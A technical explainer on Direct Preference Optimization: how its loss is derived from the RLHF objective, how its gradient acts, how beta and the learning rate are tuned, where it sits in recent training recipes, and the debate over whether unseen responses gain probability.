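# Direct Preference Optimization, Unseen Responses and Exploration

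## How DPO trains a model from pairs of responses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and DPO adjusts the language model to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. DPO doesn't need a separate model of what people like or a reinforcement learning loop. In their experiments, it controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF did, and it matched or improved on RLHF in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

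A language model can produce far more responses than anyone could compare, and training on a few thousand pairs also changes the probabilities of responses outside those pairs. How this happens, and whether a model can search for good responses that no pair contains, depend on the details of DPO's loss. The loss has a short derivation that uses only a few concepts.

### Policies, preference pairs and reward models

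A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a complete response. For each prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ and called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The probabilities are tiny, so calculations use their natural logarithms, which add up token by token. A response with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of about 4 in a billion billion.

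A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels are relative, so both responses may be poor, and the pair doesn't record how strongly the chosen one was preferred.

RLHF converts such labels into scores by means of a reward model, ordinarily a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Since the data contain wins and no numbers, fitting this network requires an assumption about how scores produce wins. RLHF and DPO make the same assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

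$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. The derivation of DPO relies on this fact. The model also rules out circular preferences. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C, but the preferences in labels from a crowd with mixed tastes can be circular.

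The last concept is a measure of how far one policy is from another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of one policy from another is the average, over responses drawn from the first policy, of the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the first policy to its probability under the second. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the policies. For example, if only two responses exist, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under one policy and 0.5 each under the other, the divergence of the first policy from the second is 0.37, and that of the second from the first is 0.51. RLHF puts the trained policy first, so the average is over responses that the trained policy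 produces. The divergence is therefore large when the trained policy often gives responses that the other policy would hardly ever give.

### The objective of RLHF

RLHF starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers to imitate. Developers then collect preference pairs, fit a reward model to them, and train the policy $\pi$ to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the prompts:

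$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the SFT model itself. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. It is accurate for responses like those in its training data, but a policy trained to maximize reward alone would drift towards text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

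Solving this problem by reinforcement learning is laborious. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has the policy generate responses, scores them with the reward model, updates the policy in small steps, and repeats with new responses. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, gives figures for one early pipeline of 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for the SFT stage and 60 for the PPO stage. These figures don't include everything that post-training requires.

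### From the objective to a loss

DPO begins from the observation that the RLHF problem has an exact solution on paper. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, sets out the algebra line by line. Because the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, both terms of the objective fit under one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

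Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ combines all the terms into one logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their own sum, the normaliser $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that. What remains is a genuine KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$, and $\log Z(x)$ is the same whatever the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

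$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the second has a reward higher by 0.1. At beta 0.1, the best policy gives them 0.46 and 0.54, so the second response becomes the more likely one. At beta 1, the probabilities barely change, to 0.68 and 0.32. A response that has zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability however high its reward.

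Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. The next step is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \Big( \log Z(x) + \log \pi^{*}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \Big)$$

Any policy is thus the best policy for some reward, and the formula recovers that reward from the policy's probabilities, up to a term $\beta \log Z(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this term can be dropped without loss of generality, because any reward gives the same Bradley–Terry predictions as some reward of the form $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A reward of this form is called the implicit reward, written here as $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for a policy $\pi_\theta$ with trainable weights $\theta$.

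Now the indifference of the Bradley–Terry model to a common shift pays off. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels when one subtracts them. The sum that no computer could evaluate has gone. Only four probabilities are left, those of the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ under the policy and under the reference model. Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood, that is, making the recorded labels as probable as possible, means minimising

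$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

DPO fits an ordinary logistic regression to the margin, which is the difference between two implicit rewards, and averages the loss over a list of pairs. Training doesn't generate text or use a second network to score responses.

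The derivation shows only that DPO and RLHF share a solution if Bradley–Terry holds, the policy can represent that solution, and the comparisons cover enough responses to determine the reward. Real data sets fall far short of the last condition, and the DPO loss has no term for responses outside the pairs. The KL penalty also works differently in the two methods. In RLHF, the optimiser keeps measuring the KL divergence on new responses drawn from the policy. In DPO, as Lambert points out, the data set and the chosen beta determine the final distance from the reference model. Beta is a constant in the loss, and no training step measures how far the policy has moved.

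### What the gradient does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the weights alters the loss fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, w \,( g_c - g_r ) \,\big], \qquad w = \sigma(-m)$$

Here $m$ is the margin of the pair, and $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the policy's log-probability for the chosen and the rejected response. An optimiser steps against the gradient of the loss, so the bracket pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, and exactly 0.5 when they are equal. It is close to 0 when the order is right and the margin is large, so those pairs contribute little. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight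 and so weighted all pairs equally, the model could degenerate. The factor beta scales the whole step.

The reference model influences training only through the weight. Its probabilities are constants, so their derivatives are zero and it doesn't appear in the bracket. The weight on a pair shrinks as the margin over the reference grows, but no term in the gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

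### One pair at beta 0.1

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −38, which makes the rejected response about 7 times as likely. The policy starts training as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin are initially zero, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and the gradient weight is 0.5. After some training, the values are as follows.

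| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −39 | −41 |
| Difference (log-ratio) | +1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward at beta 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. The policy's implied probability that the chosen response is preferred is $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.599$, the loss has fallen to $-\log 0.599 \approx 0.513$, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.401$.

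The chosen response is now 2.7 times as probable as before and the rejected one about 20 times less probable, and the policy now ranks the chosen response first. But the weight has dropped by only a fifth, so training will keep pushing the two responses apart at nearly the original strength. To bring the loss on this pair down to 0.1, the gap between the two log-ratios would have to grow from 4 to about 22.5. Three quarters of the margin so far comes from the rejected response becoming less probable. This is typical. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a common open-source implementation, notes that DPO usually widens the margin more by suppressing rejected responses than by raising chosen ones.

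With beta at 0.5, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of 2, a loss of 0.127 and a weight of 0.119. A larger beta produces a larger margin from the same change in log-probabilities, so the gradient from a pair fades after a smaller departure from the reference model. This is how a high beta keeps the policy close to the reference model. A high beta also multiplies the gradient at the start of training, which is why some accounts describe it as strengthening the preference signal. The two descriptions are compatible because beta affects both the size of the first steps and how far the policy moves before the gradient fades.

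### Running DPO in practice

In the original recipe, developers sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, have people label them, and then minimise the loss with that SFT model as both starting point and reference. The pairs are relevant because training starts from the model that produced them, so they consist of responses it might really give. When developers reuse a public data set whose source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend ordinary training on the chosen responses first, to bring the reference model closer to the distribution the pairs came from.

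The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a plain DPO run that converged but left the model less accurate than its SFT starting point. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of many sub-networks, and the same recipe caused no such loss on a model without sub-networks. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over the sub-networks, which they had configured for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. When they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the quality of responses while preserving reasoning.

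The preference labels need not come from people. Lambert reports that most DPO today uses preferences from a strong model, and that including some responses from the model in training helps the loss act on text that model would produce. Later work emphasizes the difference in quality within a pair. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented family of models, reports that further supervised training on the reasoning of a strong model, Qwen3 32B, harmed the Olmo model. The same texts became useful when each was paired with a much worse response and the model was trained on the contrast. Instella-MoE used the resulting data, in which the weaker texts come from Qwen3 0.6B. This is good evidence that training on pairs can improve a model when imitation no longer does, though both recipes rely heavily on another model's output.

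The number of pairs varies as much as their origin. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which trains a model to operate software tools, uses only 1,150 pairs. Each pair isolates a single decision, and the label depends on how the task turned out afterward. The loss includes only the two turns that diverge, so the later steps affect the label, but training doesn't directly raise or lower their probability.

**Reference model and length.** The reference model doesn't change during an ordinary run, so its log-probabilities need to be computed only once. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computes them for every pair before the first update, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. Standard DPO sums the log-probabilities over all tokens in a response, so small changes per token can add up to a large log-ratio in a long response. The variant in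 the Olmo recipe divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. Beta values from the two formulas are therefore not directly comparable. Olmo uses a beta of 5, while 0.1 is usual in standard DPO, but for two responses of 500 tokens each, Olmo's value is equivalent to a beta of 0.01 in the standard loss.

**Beta and learning rate.** The learning rate sets the size of each update, and it interacts with beta, so developers have to tune the two together. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough evidence in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained five sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of both settings. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale, a chess-style rating built on the Bradley–Terry model, so the best version would win 84.5% of comparisons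 with the worst. That gap is larger than DPO's whole gain over the SFT model, which was 176 points, and the worst combinations ended below the SFT model.

Settings that worked well for one model size or data set also did not reliably work well for another. The best learning rate rose from the smallest model to the next and then fell as models got larger. Mahadik and colleagues tried the same nine combinations of settings on two preference data sets. For their two largest models, the combination chosen on the first data set was the worst of the nine on the second. However, they trained each combination only once, and the best beta on the first data set, 0.01, was the lowest they tried, so the true optimum may be lower still. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest effects of either setting. It trained models to decide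 whether two sentences paraphrase each other, with the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect label as the rejected one. Much less can go wrong in this task than in open conversation, so the result is weak evidence that these settings matter little for chat models.

Published DPO settings vary widely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values of beta from 0.01 to 0.3 on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), which applies DPO in successive stages, used a learning rate 50 times the original default.

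| Source | Form of the loss | Beta | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, default | Standard | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mahadik and colleagues, best for chat at 4 billion parameters | Standard | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | Standard | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* | Standard | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| *Olmo 3* | Divided by length | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

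**Stopping.** Most data sets contain each pair once, with one label. For such a pair the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Beta alone therefore cannot stop the policy from drifting, and the number of training steps matters as much. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target. In Lambert's formulation, the target is a gap of $1/(2\beta)$ between the two log-ratios. At beta 0.1 the target is 5, so the pair in the worked example, with its gap of 4, would already be close to it. With the standard loss, developers have to decide when to stop, and *Olmo 3* reports that training past an optimum made its models worse.

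The loss on pairs held back from training is a poor guide for choosing settings. Mahadik and colleagues rated each combination of settings from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. The combination with the lowest held-out loss averaged 0.62 on conversational benchmarks, and for the smallest model it was the worst of all. Part of the problem is that the loss itself depends on beta, but even when they compared learning rates at a fixed beta, lower loss did not reliably go with better benchmark results. A deeper reason is probably that held-out loss measures how well the policy separates two responses supplied to it, while users see the responses it writes.

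They advise judging the model's own responses on several conversational benchmarks and checking whether individual skills, such as mathematics, have worsened. This does not necessarily require finishing every run. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the combinations already correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the combination ranked first at that point also ranked first at the end.

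### Offline, iterative and online DPO

The training described so far is offline DPO, in which the pairs are fixed before training begins. Iterative DPO works in rounds. In each round, the current model generates new responses, a person or a judge model labels them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The improved model then generates the responses for the next round and often becomes the new reference model as well. In online DPO, each round is a single batch. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an openly developed family of models, uses offline and online DPO one after the other. Its online stage keeps the prompts of an existing data set and discards the responses and labels. For each batch, the current policy generates new responses, a judge model picks a good and a bad one, and the weights are updated before the next batch, with beta set to 0.1. All three forms of DPO use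 the same loss but differ in where the responses come from. A policy trained only on its own responses can be slow to find any that are much better than those it already generates.

### DPO's place in current training recipes

Openly documented models of 2025 and 2026 mostly use DPO as a middle stage, after supervised training and before reinforcement learning. For *Limite 1B* (2026), the developers first train a small model on the output of a stronger one, then apply a short DPO run, followed by three runs of reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* follows DPO with another method that aligns the model with a written charter. Lambert lists SmolLM 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 as other recent models trained with DPO, and LFM2 uses a length-normalised version on partly fresh data. Microsoft (2026) also offers DPO to customers fine-tuning models on its Foundry platform. In image generation, the survey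 *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) found that ten leading technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 converged on DPO together with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Other developers have moved on from DPO. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning across many task environments, and RLHF as its post-training stages. Lambert, who has worked on several DPO-trained models, thinks most laboratories now have the engineering capacity for methods that can produce better models. He thinks DPO can lead to a solid model but not the best one, and that it may contribute least where the rest of the training recipe is cleanest. He offers this as a hypothesis, and the leading companies publish too little about their training to settle it. One reason he gives for DPO's limit is that offline DPO can draw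 only on the responses its data set covers.

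## Why unseen responses can gain probability

The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. All the probabilities for a prompt must add up to 1, so any probability the compared responses lose in total goes to responses outside the data. Critics of DPO have drawn three separate conclusions: that the loss permits unseen responses to gain probability, that the gradient makes them gain it, and that they gain it regardless of quality. The loss does permit this, but the gradient raises their probability under some conditions and lowers it under others. The best-known argument that DPO actively favours unseen responses rests on an identity that holds for every policy.

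The word "unseen" also has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that no labelled comparison contains the response, or that the reference model would hardly ever write it. The reference model may often give a stock reply that appears in no comparison, and a comparison may contain a stronger model's answer that the reference model would almost never produce. Below, "unseen" means absent from the labelled comparisons, and "rare" means improbable under the reference model.

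### Policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and the only label in the data is that A is better than B. The table gives each response's probability under the reference model and two candidate policies, P and Q.

| | A | B | C | D | DPO loss at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.693 |
| Policy P | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.621 |
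| Policy Q | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.621 |

P is roughly what a developer would want, since it moves probability from B to A and leaves the rest alone. Q gives D a probability of 0.9, although nobody has compared D with any other response, and lowers A's from 0.4 to 0.06. The two policies have the same loss because the loss depends only on how much the ratio of A's probability to B's has changed from the reference model. That ratio rises from 4/3 under the reference model to 6 under both policies, a factor of 4.5. The logarithm of 4.5 is 1.504, multiplying by beta gives a margin of 0.150, and the loss, $-\log \sigma(0.150)$, is 0.621.

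Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general rule in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by one common factor and divide the remaining probability among the other responses in any way, and the new policy will also minimise the loss. This operation leaves the loss unchanged even if the original policy doesn't minimise it, because the common factor cancels within each pair. The same operation turns P into Q. For example, a factor of 0.1 turns 0.6 and 0.1 into 0.06 and 0.01, and C and D can split the remaining 0.93 in any proportion.

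*C2-DPO* (2025) makes the same point geometrically. On a plot of the chosen response's probability against the rejected one's, each value of the loss corresponds to a straight line through the origin, because the loss fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities. For P and Q, the line runs from just above (0, 0), where both responses have almost no probability, to (0.857, 0.143), where C and D have none. Lowering the loss tilts the line towards the chosen response, but both probabilities can still be close to zero.

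Minimizing the loss completely doesn't help either. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) show this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* for a simple case, where every response has its own free parameter and no response appears in more than one pair. At every global optimum, the probability ratio of each chosen response to its rejected partner is then infinite, relative to the reference model. A policy reaches an optimum by giving the rejected responses zero probability and each chosen response any probability above zero, so almost all the probability can go to responses that appear in no pair. This is true for any beta above zero, since beta can only slow the approach to the optimum. They call the result an odd kind of overfitting because an overfitted model normally produces its training examples too often, while this one might almost never produce the chosen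 ones.

RLHF would penalize Q more than P, because the KL divergence from the reference model is 1.77 for Q and 0.13 for P. Even so, at beta 0.1, Q is exactly the best policy for a reward model that scores D 0.41 higher than A and C the same as A. That reward model fits the one label just as well as the reward model for which P is best. The label doesn't determine how good D is, whether it is used to train a separate reward model or used directly in DPO.

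If people had also compared C and D with A enough times to estimate how often each wins, all the ratios would be fixed and only one policy would minimise the loss. Theoretical work often assumes this kind of coverage. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) give every response a positive chance of entering a comparison, "to avoid degenerate identifiability issues", and then obtain a unique optimum for IPO. This assumption is reasonable for a theorem about a fixed list of candidates, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ responses of 20 tokens, and no data set will connect more than a tiny fraction of them.

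*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls the problem "likelihood underdetermination" and attributes it to a shortcut in DPO's regulariser, the part of the objective meant to keep the policy near the reference model. In the complete regulariser, the probabilities of all unobserved responses have the same fixed ratio to their reference probabilities, which provides a baseline against which labelled responses can rise or fall. Computing the complete regulariser exactly would require going through every response the sampling distribution could produce, so any practical method has to approximate it.

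A response can also be in the data and still carry almost no weight in the loss. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes a case with three responses, in which $y_a$ is better than $y_b$ and both are far better than $y_c$. The pairs come from the initial model itself, and there is no sampling error. Suppose that model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, and the better response wins every comparison. A policy with probabilities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90 then lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to about 0.592 at beta 0.1, although it gives the worst response 90% of the time. The policy ranks $y_a$ above $y_b$, and the loss depends almost entirely on that comparison because only one pair in 250 contains $y_c$. Minimising the loss completely would correct this, since the few pairs with $y_c$ still affect it. But a lower loss does not show that the policy's own responses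 have improved, even when the initial model wrote the pairs.

### Xu's counterexample and two small tests

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known statement of the permission argument in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They prove that every policy PPO-based RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some policies that do. The proof of the first half follows the derivation of DPO. Inserting a reward model that fits the labels as well as possible into the formula for the best policy gives a policy whose DPO loss equals the reward model's loss on the labels. So if RLHF exploits an error in the reward model, DPO can arrive at the same bad policy.

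Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and $y_3$ a probability of 0. The only preference label is that $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^{\beta})$. This loss is at its minimum whenever $b$ is 0 and $a$ is not, so a policy that gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.1 and $y_3$ a probability of 0.9 is optimal. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its optimal policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.

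The two methods differ in this example only because the reference model gives $y_3$ zero probability. If it gave $y_3$ even a tiny probability, some reward model would fit the label perfectly and make 0.9 the right probability for $y_3$, so RLHF could reach the policy too. Language models compute probabilities with a function that never returns an exact zero, so the example is a boundary case. The theorem establishes that DPO inherits RLHF's problem with unlabelled responses, but its claim that DPO has an additional problem is much weaker for real models.

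Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, dispute the counterexample on other grounds. They prove that an unseen response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after DPO training, and they call the contrary claim false. In their model of training, each step changes a response's probability in proportion to its current value, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues describe which policies minimise the loss, while Ma and colleagues describe the policy that training reaches when it starts from the reference model.

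Both groups also ran small experiments and got opposite results. Xu and colleagues set up 8 prompts with 8 possible responses each, one of them the best. They trained small neural networks on a random set of pairs that left out many responses. DPO raised the probability of some of the omitted responses above the reference level, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The separately trained reward model also overrated omitted responses, but PPO, with its explicit KL penalty, gave low probability to the omitted responses marked in the paper and found the best responses.

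An unseen response can therefore gain substantial probability in a trained network. The experiment doesn't isolate the loss as the cause, because the network's shared weights also affect the probabilities of unseen responses. It also doesn't test rare responses, since 0.11 is close to an equal share among eight. Its unseen responses were possible under the reference model, whereas the one in the counterexample had zero probability.

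Ma and colleagues used 20 prompts with 20 responses each, and left out 0%, 20% or 40% of the prompt–response combinations. The preferences fell off smoothly with distance from the best response. They saw no obvious problem with the omitted responses. Ordinary DPO earned an average reward of 4.28 with nothing omitted, 3.98 with 20% omitted and 4.71 with 40% omitted. Ma and colleagues suggest that the problem in the earlier test came from its artificial structure, in which one response is right and all the others are equally wrong. They may be right, since a network can more easily estimate the value of an omitted response when its neighbours have similar values. But average reward is a coarse measure, because a response can gain probability it doesn't deserve without the average falling.

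Ma and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about the cause. In the introduction, they attribute the overrating of unseen responses to DPO's imbalanced gradients. But they later prove that, under an independence assumption, DPO's loss overrates these responses less than the more balanced losses do. They conclude that PPO's advantage probably comes from its regularisation towards the reference model.

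### The gradient with one logit per response

Whether training takes a policy towards P or towards Q depends on the steps it takes. The simplest model of these steps gives each response its own adjustable score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of response $y$, and the sum runs over all responses to the prompt. Raising $z_y$ by a small amount $\delta$ raises $\log \pi(y)$ by $(1 - \pi(y))\delta$. It also lowers the log-probability of every other response by $\pi(y)\delta$, because it increases the denominator.

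The DPO gradient contains the difference between the gradients of the log-probabilities of A and B. The softmax denominator contributes the same terms to both, so those terms cancel. Each step therefore raises the logit of A in proportion to $\beta w$, lowers the logit of B by the same amount, and leaves the logits of all other responses unchanged, where $w$ is the weight that shrinks as the margin grows. After any number of steps, the logit of A has risen by some total $s$ and the logit of B has fallen by the same $s$.

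C and D still change, because the denominator has changed. Their new probabilities are their old ones multiplied by

$$F(s) = \frac{1}{\pi_A e^{s} + \pi_B e^{-s} + 1 - \pi_A - \pi_B}$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the starting probabilities of A and B. This factor is the same for every unseen response. It grows with $s$ only as long as $\pi_A e^{s}$ is smaller than $\pi_B e^{-s}$, that is, as long as A is currently less likely than B. The unseen responses stop gaining when A draws level with B. They are back at their starting probabilities when $s$ equals $\log(\pi_B/\pi_A)$, at which point A and B have exactly swapped places, and after that they fall below.

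Suppose the reference model ranks the pair in the wrong order and gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Shift $s$ | A | B | C | D | Factor for C and D | DPO loss at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 1.21 | 0.644 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.27 | 0.607 |
| 1.79 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.530 |
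| 2 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.513 |

Early in training, B loses a lot of probability, more than A gains, because A starts with a low probability. The rest goes to C and D. Later, A's probability is large enough that it gains from every other response. The loss falls in both phases, so it isn't enough on its own to tell which phase training has reached.

In the first reference model, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, A is already more likely than B, so C and D lose probability from the first step. When the loss has fallen to 0.621, the policy is about (0.66, 0.11, 0.16, 0.08). P and Q have the same loss, but training with separate logits reaches neither. It can't reach Q, which makes D thirty times as likely as C, because it multiplies the probabilities of C and D by a common factor, so D always stays half as likely as C.

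The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the result of Fisch and colleagues, whose setting also gives each response its own parameter. Some optima in that setting put almost all the probability on unseen responses. But if the parameters are logits and training starts from the reference model, gradient descent raises every chosen logit, lowers every rejected one and leaves the others unchanged, so the chosen responses eventually get nearly all the probability. Justifying Fisch and colleagues' expectation that typical data sets lead to degenerate policies therefore requires some further fact about how real models train.

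Ma and colleagues derive the many-pair version of the free-logit result, for small steps and with beta set to 1. In their formula, the change in the probability $\pi_i$ of response $i$ is proportional to

$$\pi_i \Big( w_i - \sum_j w_j \pi_j \Big)$$

where $w_i$ adds up the gradient weights of the pairs that response $i$ won and subtracts those of the pairs it lost. An unseen response has a $w_i$ of zero, which leaves only the sum, and the sum is the same for all of them. With one pair, the change for an unseen response is proportional to the probability of B minus that of A, as in the table. With many pairs, unseen responses gain when the losing responses together outweigh the winning ones, counting each by its probability and its gradient weight. This could well happen at the start of training if the chosen responses come from a stronger model and are in a style that the trained model rarely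 uses. The derivation assumes that the logits respond to the model's weights about equally strongly and independently of one another. Ma and colleagues justify the independence partly by simplicity, and they measured a slightly negative correlation instead.

*3D-Properties* (2024) lists a "dispersion effect on unseen responses" among DPO's basic properties, meaning that as training goes on, chosen and rejected responses both become less likely and other responses more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that if the chosen and rejected responses together are expected to lose probability, other responses must gain it. This follows because probabilities sum to one, and it happens in the first rows of the table, where the combined probability of A and B falls from 0.70 to 0.62. But A's own probability rises in every row. When the free-logit model is trained on only one pair, the chosen response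 always gains probability because no other logit rises. A chosen response can lose probability in this model only through competition, such as when a different pair raises a more probable chosen response faster. Any other fall in both members of a pair needs a cause outside the DPO loss.

Some authors attribute this gain in probability to the slope of the loss with respect to the probabilities of A and B. Ma and colleagues point out that once B is less likely than A, the loss is steeper in the probability of B, by a factor of A's probability divided by B's. But training adjusts logits, and the same shift in a logit changes a small probability by less than a large one. This cancels the difference in slope, so A and B receive pushes of equal size. The unequal slopes therefore don't show that training mostly suppresses rejected responses and scatters their probability elsewhere.

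Kim and colleagues reach a seemingly different result: one step of training leaves the probability of an unseen response unchanged. Their update formula uses only the response's own derivative and has no term for the shared denominator. For complete responses the difference hardly matters, because the probabilities are so small. A chosen response with a log-probability of −40 and a rejected one with −38 have a combined probability of less than 4 in $10^{17}$. If the rejected response vanished, the probability of every other response would rise by about 3 parts in $10^{17}$.

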